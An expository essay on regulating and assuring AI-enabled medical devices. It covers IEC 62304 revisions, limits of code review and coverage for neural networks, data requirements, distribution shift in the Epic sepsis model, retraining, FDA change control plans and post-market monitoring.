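When testing cannot show that a failure rate is low enough, a manufacturer has to rely partly on how carefully it developed the software. This makes sense for a pump's keypad, because someone wrote down how the pump should treat each key press and a reviewer can compare the code with that description. Nobody writes down how a neural network should recognise a disease, so it is less clear what a careful development process shows about the network's answers.

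### Specifying a collapsed lung

Suppose a manufacturer wants to build software that will "flag every collapsed lung on a chest X-ray". A lung collapses when air leaks into the space between it and the chest wall. A small collapse may heal by itself, but a large one can be fatal. The software receives an image from the hospital's computers, checks that it shows a chest, shrinks it to a standard size and passes it to a neural network with 20 million parameters. The network returns a score between 0 and 1, and the software flags the image if the score is above 0.4.

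The manufacturer can specify most of the requirements exactly, such as that the software must reject a file labelled as an X-ray of a knee. The main requirement is harder to specify, because no software will find every collapsed lung and radiologists disagree about the faint ones. A more realistic version would be "detect at least 90% of collapsed lungs in adults where the gap is wider than 1 cm, as judged by a majority of three radiologists". This is clear, but it includes a failure rate, which the manufacturer must measure to show that it has met the requirement. The current IEC 62304 does not require manufacturers to state a failure rate, even for the most dangerous software.

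A design document can list the network's layers and how they connect. It won't explain how to recognise a collapsed lung, since developers could train a network of the same design to find broken wrists instead.

Code review still works well for the code around the network. Some X-ray machines store white as the highest number and others as the lowest. If the program doesn't convert one kind into the other, the network receives a negative of the image and may miss an obvious collapse. A careful reviewer could spot the missing conversion, but a trial at hospitals with only one kind of machine would not reveal it.

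Reviewers can also check the code that trains and tests the network. Suppose a patient had four X-rays, and the program put three in the training data and the fourth in the test data. The network might do well on the fourth because it had already learned what that patient's chest looked like. If this happened with many patients, the measured sensitivity would be too high, and the confidence interval would not show the problem. An engineer could find it by comparing the patient IDs in the two sets. The measured failure rate of a learned model therefore depends partly on process assurance.

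A reviewer could print out all 20 million parameters, but no single number is right or wrong in the way a line of code can be. This also limits traceability. The manufacturer can link the requirement to the parameter file, the training images and the test results, but not to the particular parameters that detect a collapsed lung. In ordinary software, traceability analysis can also reveal code that no requirement calls for, but it cannot reveal that a network has learned something beyond its requirements.

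### Full coverage from two X-rays

The code that runs a neural network is short, because it repeats the same few operations. A typical layer calculates:

output = max(0, W × input + b)

W and b are tables of parameters, and the max function replaces negative numbers with zero. The program runs this line on every image, so a single X-ray can achieve full statement coverage of the network's code. Two X-rays, one scoring above 0.4 and one below, can achieve full decision coverage.

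If an engineer replaced all 20 million parameters with random numbers, the software would be guessing, but two X-rays, one on each side of the cut-off, would still give full coverage. Coverage depends on the code, which is the same whether the network is good or useless.

An engineer could instead treat each use of the max function as a decision, because it either passes a number through or replaces it with zero. A network with 1,000 such decisions has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of outcomes, a number with 302 digits. Testing both outcomes of every decision might take only a few images, but the tester would not know what to check, because no requirement specifies what any single decision should do.

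Now suppose that four out of five patients with a collapsed lung in the manufacturer's data already had a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The network might learn to look for the tube. It could then find 95% of the collapsed lungs with a drain and only 50% of those without. On test data with the same mix of patients, its sensitivity would be:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

In an emergency department, where hardly anyone has a drain yet, it would be close to 50%. The design, code, traceability records and coverage figures could all be in perfect order.

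Training also involves chance, since it usually starts from random parameters. If the manufacturer trained the network twice on the same images, it might get two networks that each found 90% of collapsed lungs but missed different patients. The development records would be the same for both, apart from the random seed. Process assurance has never fully determined how a program behaves. Knight and Leveson's 27 versions came from one specification and also differed, but a reviewer could read each one and look for its faults.

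### The draft second edition of IEC 62304

The IEC is revising its software standard and wants the second edition to cover all health software, including software that uses AI. But the draft's scope excludes "data quality and validation of emergent characteristics or functionality" of AI software. Manufacturers can turn to other standards for what the IEC calls the "unique performance characteristics" of their AI.

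The current edition already leaves out validation of the finished device, as IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) points out, so this exclusion is a smaller change than it seems. But the current edition requires manufacturers to test software against the software's requirements. The ability to detect a collapsed lung comes from training, so a manufacturer could argue that it is "emergent functionality" and therefore excluded. Assessors would still judge compliance by inspecting documents, and if they accepted that argument, a manufacturer could comply in full with a network that missed half of all collapsed lungs.

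The draft has little AI content, and the amount may be shrinking. Mannion (2025), in *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, found one AI requirement in the first committee draft, a three-page requirement on planning with a seven-page annex of guidance. IntuitionLabs, citing the German association VDE, reports that by July 2026 the AI material was in an annex with no new mandatory requirements. Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, based on a talk by Christian Kaestner of the drafting team, reports that AI was deliberately kept to a small part of the standard.

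The draft also replaces the three software safety classes with two "process rigour levels". Level I essentially replaces class A, and Level II replaces classes B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). According to Kaestner and Furlong's webinar slides, *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, software qualifies for Level I if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm would be negligible, although the wording may change. The X-ray software would probably be in Level II if doctors relied on it to decide whom to treat. If it only moved suspicious images up a radiologist's queue, the manufacturer might argue for Level I.

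Mannion expects that manufacturers of class B software will have to meet the requirements that now apply to class C, so they would have the most extra work. The Johner Institute reports a discussion about letting manufacturers restore something like the distinction between B and C within Level II.

Kaestner and Furlong also describe a change to the rule that manufacturers must assume software will fail. When choosing a level, manufacturers would assume a 100% probability that the software contains defects, but they could use a lower likelihood of failure if they justified it. Unlike the current rule, this separates faults from failures. It could also allow manufacturers to use a measured failure rate, although the slides do not explain what would count as justification.

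None of this will take effect soon. The IEC circulated the first committee draft in 2025 and received almost 1,500 comments. In early July 2026, the Johner Institute expected a second committee draft within weeks. It reported that the IEC forecast publication in October 2028, but thought 2029 might be more realistic. The IEC committee responsible for medical equipment also gave 2028 as its target in a business plan, IEC (2026).

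Some companies have told their customers to expect the second edition of IEC 62304 by August 2026. They include MedDeviceGuide and Critical Software, whose *IEC 62304 Edition 2* gives the publication date as 12 August. When Mannion wrote about the draft in March 2025, August 2026 was the proposed date, but he warned that an earlier attempt at a second edition had failed. The project record for the new edition, IEC's *Health software*, lists only a committee draft for May 2026. A draft at that stage still has to go through two formal votes.

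### Managing the data

Supporters of process assurance can reply that developers do record what shapes a network's behaviour, though much of that record concerns data rather than code. A manufacturer can specify, review and trace its images as it does its code. Regulators are also interested in this approach, and in April 2026 their international forum, the IMDRF, issued a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026).

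The most detailed rules on data are in IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), a specification also known as IEC PAS 63621. The manufacturer must decide which characteristics the data should have for the device's intended use, set acceptance criteria for them and explain its choices. For the X-ray software, the manufacturer might require that at least half of the images showing a collapsed lung come from patients without a drain, and that a third of all images come from portable bedside machines.

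The manufacturer must then document how well the data cover the intended patients and conditions, and check the data against its criteria. If a dataset fails, the manufacturer must determine whether the data or their preparation was at fault. It must keep the data for final verification separate from the data for training and tuning. It must also consider whether the data could contribute to a hazardous situation, for example through a bias that leads doctors to give the wrong treatment. The IEC calls data without adequate records of how they were collected "data of unknown provenance", which resembles its term for ready-made software with an undocumented history.

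These checks could prevent the problem with chest drains, which code review could not have found. But the IEC defines data quality as the ability of data to meet the manufacturer's own requirements. If nobody at the company thinks of drains, a collection full of them will pass the checks. Leveson makes the same complaint about standards for ordinary software.

Good data also do not guarantee that a network learns the right thing. Even if half the patients had no drain, the network could rely on some other clue, such as a mark that portable machines leave on the image. Portable machines and collapsed lungs are both common in intensive care.

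### Analysing the risks

In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives advice on applying ISO 14971, the standard on medical device risks, to machine learning. It adds no requirements to that standard. It excludes large language models and generative AI, so it was not written for a model that summarises patients' records.

The final draft of ISO/TS 24971-2, which went to a vote in February, advises manufacturers that the team analysing a device's risks should include people who understand the data and how doctors will use the device. It also advises them to set the acceptance criteria at the start, so that test results don't influence what they accept. It warns that unforeseen failures can always occur, even after good development, and that some will be silent. If the X-ray software misses a collapsed lung, it raises no flag, and a radiologist may take that as reassurance.

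One suggested check for demographic bias comes close to testing what a network has learned. A tester submits a patient's record, resubmits it with the age or gender changed, and compares the two diagnoses. A tester could do something similar with the X-ray software by digitally erasing a chest drain from an image. If the score then fell sharply, the manufacturer would know that it had a problem. But as with the data requirements, someone would first have to suspect that the software was relying on drains.

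ISO also says that manufacturers must test the model to verify that the device meets its acceptance criteria. If nobody can estimate the probability of harm, ISO tells manufacturers to judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone, much as the IEC does for software. Manufacturers won't need to rely on severity alone for many wrong answers, because they can measure how often the X-ray software misses a collapsed lung and then estimate how many of those patients would come to harm.

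### Arguing that a model is safe

A *safety argument* sets out why a system is safe enough for a particular use, with each claim resting on narrower claims or on evidence. In 2021 researchers at the University of York published a method for building such arguments for learned software, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Developers work through six stages and produce a part of the argument at each. For the X-ray software, the argument might look like this:

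| Stage | Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The manufacturer understands what the network does in the hospital and which hazards it affects | Description of the radiologists' work and a hazard analysis |
| Safety requirements | Finding 90% of collapsed lungs wider than 1 cm is enough to control the hazard | Review by radiologists and emergency doctors |
| Data | The images suit these requirements | Records of patients, machines, labels and drains |
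| Training | The developers chose and trained a suitable network | Reasons for the design, and results on development data |
| Verification | The network meets the requirements on data its developers did not use | Measured sensitivity, including results for patients without drains |
| Deployment | The network works as part of the hospital's systems | Integration tests, and checks that reject unsuitable images |

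The method shows more clearly than a pile of documents which evidence supports which claim. An assessor could see, for example, that the claim about data depended on the manufacturer having counted the drains. But only the verification evidence measures how often the network finds a collapsed lung. The other five claims could be true of a network that missed half of all collapsed lungs, although they affect how far anyone should trust the measured figure.

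A well-organised argument can also be persuasive and wrong. The people who write it usually want permission to sell the device, so they have an incentive to look for favourable evidence. An assessor who tried to disprove each claim would be a useful check.

The IEC seems to accept that development records need to be supplemented with measurements, because it is drafting separate standards for testing. BSI's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices*, a summary of the draft IEC 63450, describes tests of the AI component in addition to the software tests in IEC 62304. DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) shows that the draft was open for public comment in Germany until 24 September.

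Another draft, CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence enabled Medical Devices* (2025), would apply directly to the X-ray software because it covers AI that analyses lung images. Its method is to compare the software's output with a reference answer on a set of test images, and it includes advice on calculating the sample size, analysing errors and trying extreme or abnormal images. The IEC is therefore dividing the work much as the FDA did for IDx-DR, with process assurance for the software and performance testing for its answers.

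### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls might show whether AI-enabled devices fail because of ordinary software faults or because their models give wrong answers. Two 2025 studies examined FDA recalls, and IntuitionLabs summarises both.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., *JAMA Health Forum*) examined 950 devices. Recalled devices with no reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those validated on existing patient data and 2.0 for those validated on newly collected data. Devices without reported validation were also more likely to be recalled at all, with an odds ratio of 2.8. If 5% of validated devices were recalled, for example, this ratio would mean that about 13% of the others were.

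This is some evidence in favour of testing devices on patients before sale. It is not evidence that process assurance works, because clinical validation measures performance. It also may not show that validation prevents recalls. The researchers relied on public FDA summaries, which may omit validation that some manufacturers carried out. Devices without reported validation could also be older, and so have had more time to be recalled.

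In *Regulatory Insights from 27 Years of AI/ML-Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen and colleagues attributed 50% of the recalls of AI-enabled devices to faults in device design or software design, compared with 22% for all devices cleared through the FDA's usual route. These are shares of recalls, so they do not show that AI-enabled devices fail more often. A product that is mostly software has few mechanical parts that can fail, so software faults will make up a larger share of its recalls even if those faults are rare.

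The 50% cannot be divided into ordinary faults and wrong model outputs either, because a routine that turned X-rays into negatives and a network that looked for chest drains instead of collapsed lungs would both count as design faults. To tell them apart, investigators would have to check whether the code did what its designers intended. If it did, and the software still missed the collapsed lung, the error came from the model.

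Recalls probably also undercount wrong outputs. The FDA authorised IDx-DR knowing that it would miss some cases of retinopathy. One more missed case is no reason for a recall, but a fault that put results in the wrong patient's record would be. So even if most recalls of AI-enabled devices came from ordinary software faults, most of the wrong outputs that patients received could still come from the models.

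### Does a stricter process lead to fewer failures?

There is surprisingly little good evidence that process assurance reduces failures in ordinary software, which makes it harder to defend for learned software. Neither the FDA's analysis of recalls in the 1990s nor the aviation record that Daniels and Tudor cite compares carefully developed software with carelessly developed software.

Kaestner describes even the merger of classes B and C as a simplification, though he doubts it will turn out to be one. He does not suggest that class B software has failed too often or that class C software has been measurably safer.

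Simply comparing failure rates between the classes would be misleading. Class C software controls the most dangerous devices, so hospitals are more likely to report its failures, and it may also be more complex. A researcher could find that class C software failed more often even if the extra work had prevented many failures.

The second edition may provide a better opportunity. If the IEC keeps the two levels, manufacturers will have to give many class B programs a more thorough design and review without changing what the programs do. Researchers could run the old and new versions of each program on the same inputs, drawn at random from its operational profile, and count each version's failures. With enough programs, they could estimate how much the extra work changed the failure rate.

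## Whether a measured failure rate holds in use and after updates

A test on inputs from an operational profile measures the failure rate of one version of a program under that profile. A year later, a hospital may be using the program on different patients, and the manufacturer may have released a new version. A confidence interval covers only *sampling error*, the chance variation in which cases were selected for the test, so it doesn't account for either change.

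### A rate that nearly triples

Suppose a model that reads scans is wrong on 1% of common cases and on 20% of cases of a rare type. If the rare type makes up 2% of cases, the overall failure rate is:

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.38%

If the hospital opens a specialist clinic and the rare type rises to 15% of cases, the rate becomes:

0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 20% = 3.85%

The model has not changed. The increase comes from *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it handles in use.

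If the manufacturer had tested the model on 3,000 cases before the clinic opened and found 41 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would have been about 1.0% to 1.8%. Testing 30,000 cases would have narrowed the interval around the old rate without making it a better guide to the new one.

The manufacturer could report the two types of case separately, so that a hospital could recalculate the rate for its own patients. But only about 60 of the 3,000 cases would be of the rare type, and 12 errors in 60 give an interval from about 10% to 30%. With the new mix of patients, the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 5.4%. The calculation also assumes that somebody has identified the rare type and that the model still fails on the same share of it. That share could also change if the clinic uses a different scanner.

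Ordinary software has the same problem. The oxygen alarm with the rounding fault failed a thousand times as often on the lung ward as on the surgical ward. But once an engineer has found that fault, they can list the three failing readings and work out the failure rate for any ward. The manufacturer of a neural network has to measure the rate again, because nobody can list the images on which the network fails.

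### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American company that sells electronic health record systems, makes a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from the hospital's records and alerts staff when the risk is high.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the first version on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It measured the model's *AUC*, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays.

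The gap shows that a hospital could not rely on the developer's figure. It doesn't prove that the model had deteriorated, because Epic had used different patients and may have defined sepsis differently. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of the same version in two county emergency departments, concluded that the alerts had no meaningful sensitivity and that random alerts would have had similar specificity.

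The second version has done better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four large American health systems and reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. It also reports wide variation between institutions and many false alerts. The researchers recommend that each hospital check the model on its own patients, which hospitals often don't do before adopting such tools.

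Results for the second version also depend on what counts as one trial, because the model recalculates a patient's risk repeatedly during a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for whole stays and 0.62 for individual predictions. The share of alerts that were correct was 14.5% when counted by stay and about 4% when counted by prediction, which is roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The whole-stay figures show how well the model picks out patients who will develop sepsis, while the individual-prediction figures are closer to what a nurse experiences when an alert appears.

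### Changes over time

Even at one hospital, performance may *drift*, or change over time, as patients, treatments or equipment change. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes how the early months of the coronavirus pandemic disrupted a sepsis model. Its alerts rose by 43%, and the hospital temporarily disabled it. The increase was easy to see, but the number of alerts alone is not enough to tell how many were false, because some of the new patients may have been sicker.

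Smaller changes can be harder to notice. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, based on interviews with people working on healthcare AI, lists new treatment guidelines and a switch of laboratory equipment among the possible causes of drift. A new machine might give slightly higher blood test values for the same patient. The doctors might know this and adjust, while the model would treat the higher values as a sign of illness.

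It is less clear how often deployed medical models deteriorate. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which performance deteriorated over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. It warns that this is not an estimate of the share of pathology tools that will deteriorate, and calls drift a potential risk, not an inevitable one. The 91% figure also does not distinguish small losses of accuracy from large ones.

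### What retraining changes

A manufacturer can respond to drift by retraining the model on newer data. The new version has its own failure rate and may behave differently on inputs unrelated to the reason for the update.

The code that reads a pump's keypad runs only when someone presses a key, so a programmer who changes it can sometimes show that the rest of the program is unaffected. (Programmers are sometimes wrong about this, and later changes caused most of the software recalls that the FDA analysed in the 1990s.) In a neural network, most parameters contribute to the answers for many different images. Suppose the manufacturer of software that detects collapsed lungs retrains it on X-rays from portable machines. Retraining adjusts many parameters to reduce the errors on those images, which also changes the scores for other images. An X-ray from a fixed machine that used to score 0.41,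 just above the cut-off of 0.4, might now score 0.39, and the software would no longer flag it.

The average can hide such changes. Suppose the manufacturer tests both versions on the same 1,000 patients with collapsed lungs:

| | New version finds it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version found it | 850 | 50 |
| Old version missed it | 70 | 30 |

Sensitivity has risen from 90% to 92%, but the new version misses 50 patients whom the old one would have found. It finds 70 whom the old one would have missed, a net gain of 20. The standard error of that gain is about √(50 + 70), or 11. Because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 fewer patient found to 41 more, the test doesn't quite establish that the new version is better.

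A radiologist could look through the 50 images for something they have in common. If most came from children, the manufacturer would have found a serious weakness that the rise in sensitivity concealed. But the 1,000 patients will not include every kind of case, so the manufacturer cannot rule out other weaknesses. There is at least as much reason to restart the count of successful tests after retraining as after a programmer corrects a fault.

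### When a supplier changes the model

A device's behaviour can also change without any action by its manufacturer. Suppose a company sells software that sends patients' records to another firm's language model and displays the summaries it returns. If that firm replaces the model, the company's code and instructions stay the same, but its test results no longer apply to the product its customers are using.

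The FDA raised this problem in its August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency is considering controls on changes to such devices, ranging from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device rather than rely on an evaluation of the underlying model, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This makes sense because a model with better average scores could still respond worse to one company's instructions.

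The simplest protection is a contract that lets the manufacturer stay on a fixed version and requires notice of any change. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, recommends both. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether a manufacturer could detect an unannounced change by repeating a performance test every night.

Such a test could work even for a sampling model. Suppose a manufacturer reruns the same 200 stored records each night and the model normally fails on 5% of runs, or about ten a night. Twenty or more failures would occur by chance no more than about once a year, so that many would be a good reason to call the supplier. Doctors could not grade 200 summaries every night, so the manufacturer would need an automatic grader, which could also make mistakes. Because the records never change, the test would not detect a change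 in the hospital's patients.

The FDA has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates. Device manufacturers could then refer to this information in their applications. Innolitics reports that the FDA asked how to make the scheme useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

### Predetermined change control plans

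If a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer generally has to apply to the FDA again. A *predetermined change control plan* allows the FDA to approve specified changes in advance. The agency authorised the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington, and Congress gave such plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022. The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

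A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, sets out what the manufacturer intends to change. For the X-ray software, the manufacturer might propose retraining the network to find more collapsed lungs on images from portable machines. The changes must stay within the device's intended use, so the manufacturer could not use this plan to add detection of broken ribs.

The second part is the modification protocol, which explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. An FDA outline of the protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The manufacturer of the X-ray software might specify where the new images will come from, who will label them and which parameters it may retrain. It would also have to set pass marks, such as a sensitivity of at least 90% overall and at least 85% on portable machines,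 before seeing the results. If a new version missed either mark, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan.

According to Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the previous version of the guidance, the data for this test should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. Even with such data, a manufacturer that tried many versions on the same test images and released the best one would probably overstate that version's sensitivity, because some of its score would be due to luck.

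The third part is the impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks. According to Mondaq, the manufacturer has to consider the changes together as well as one by one. If the protocol allowed each new version to have a specificity up to one percentage point lower than the version before, ten updates could all pass and still lower the specificity from 90% to 80%. The manufacturer could prevent this by comparing every version with the original.

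UpDoc is authorised to change its insulin software after sale, provided that dosing is deterministic and the software passes every automated test. These conditions suit the dosing algorithm, which should always calculate the same dose from the same numbers. They protect patients less well from errors in the conversation, because a language model that sometimes misrecognises a spoken number could pass each test once and still make that mistake with a patient the next day.

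A plan commits the manufacturer to measuring the failure rate again for the new version, by a method that the FDA has already reviewed. The plan itself does not establish that the old rate still applies. The FDA does not have to see the new result before the release, so the plan's value depends largely on how specific the protocol is and whether the manufacturer follows it. A plan also does not address changes in the patient population while the software stays the same.

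### Monitoring devices in use

The FDA has acknowledged this weakness in its usual evidence. Its *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025) noted that manufacturers evaluate many AI devices mainly on old patient data or fixed benchmarks, methods that "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked companies and hospitals how they measure performance in use, what prompts them to investigate and where they get their data.

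The FDA's 2026 discussion paper mentions several ways of monitoring generative devices, and they detect different problems:

| Method | Can it detect a changed model? | Can it detect changed patients? | Does it need doctors to judge new cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the original benchmark | Yes | No | Not if the answers can be graded automatically |
| Having clinicians review a sample of real outputs | Yes, if errors become more common | Yes, if errors become more common | Yes |
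| Watching for drift in inputs and outputs | Sometimes | Yes, if the change shows up in the data | No |

Engineers can carry out the last method in several ways. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes systems that compare new images or model scores with earlier ones. Some use a CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations so that a lasting change stands out from daily variation.

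Suppose the hospital with the new specialist clinic scans 100 patients a day and expects two of the rare type. Each day, it adds the number of rare cases to a running total on its chart and subtracts five, but never lets the total fall below zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes 20. If 15 rare cases a day begin to arrive, the total rises by ten a day and the alarm sounds on the third day. If eight a day arrive, it sounds on the seventh day. The hospital doesn't need to know whether any of the model's answers were right. But the alarm only shows that the mix of patients has changed, and someone still has to find out whether the model is making more mistakes.

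There is no settled policy on this yet. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the FDA's top priorities for the next 12 months include finalising its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices and drafting guidance on generative AI. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper has received more than 500 comments with competing advice.

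The existing rules on quality management may also need to change. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on a law firm's blog, points out that those rules require a manufacturer to verify a device again after release only when its design changes. A model whose performance drifted without a design change might therefore never have to be retested.

### Late answers and missing answers

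Monitoring can supply a random sample of the patients on whom the device is used, which tests before sale usually lack. If reviewers draw cases at random and judge them correctly, they measure the failure rate under the current operational profile. They also have far more cases to draw from. A trial of 300,000 people would be impractical, but a device that reads 100 scans a day at each of 100 hospitals would read 300,000 scans in a month.

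Finding out which answers were wrong is difficult. Suppose a retinal screening device with 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity examines 1,000 people, of whom 200 have the disease. It refers 254 people to a specialist, who confirms the disease in 174 and clears the other 80. It does not refer the remaining 746, of whom 26 have the disease. The clinics will have no record of those 26 mistakes until the disease is found in some other way. They can calculate how many referrals were justified, but not the device's sensitivity.

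They could ask a specialist to examine 200 of the 746 at random. This would probably reveal about seven missed cases, but the interval around the resulting estimate of sensitivity would run from roughly 79% to 96%. The clinics would pay for 200 extra examinations and still be unable to tell whether the device had become noticeably worse.

A model can also affect the answers used to judge it. In the county hospital study, the researchers noted that sepsis alerts may have encouraged doctors to order antibiotics and blood cultures, and that those orders may have influenced the model's score. If an early alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, a reviewer may count it as a false alarm. The researchers also warned that they may have misclassified some patients, because exactly when sepsis begins is uncertain.

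Review takes time even with good answers. Suppose the hospital with the specialist clinic has doctors check five random scans a day and investigates if they find at least nine errors in 300. It would have about a 3% chance of a false alarm at the old error rate of 1.38%, and about an 80% chance of noticing the problem at the new rate of 3.85%. But checking 300 scans would take 60 days, during which the model would read 6,000 scans and make about 230 errors, roughly 150 more than at the old rate. The CUSUM chart would have given a warning on the third day, but only if someone had thought to count the rare cases.

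It is also unclear who should do this work. A hospital may lack the staff to analyse its patients' records, and the manufacturer's engineers may not have access to them. The FDA has asked how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others should share the responsibility.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for better monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. It also says the change would save manufacturers money, but it is not neutral, because it sells them engineering and regulatory services.

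The trade is reasonable where mistakes do little harm or doctors have time to correct them. If the software misses a patient's retinopathy, the patient may be screened again a year later. The trade is much harder to defend for software that could cause a fatal dose of insulin, because the first evidence of a problem might be a death. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows evidence collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but says that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept it.
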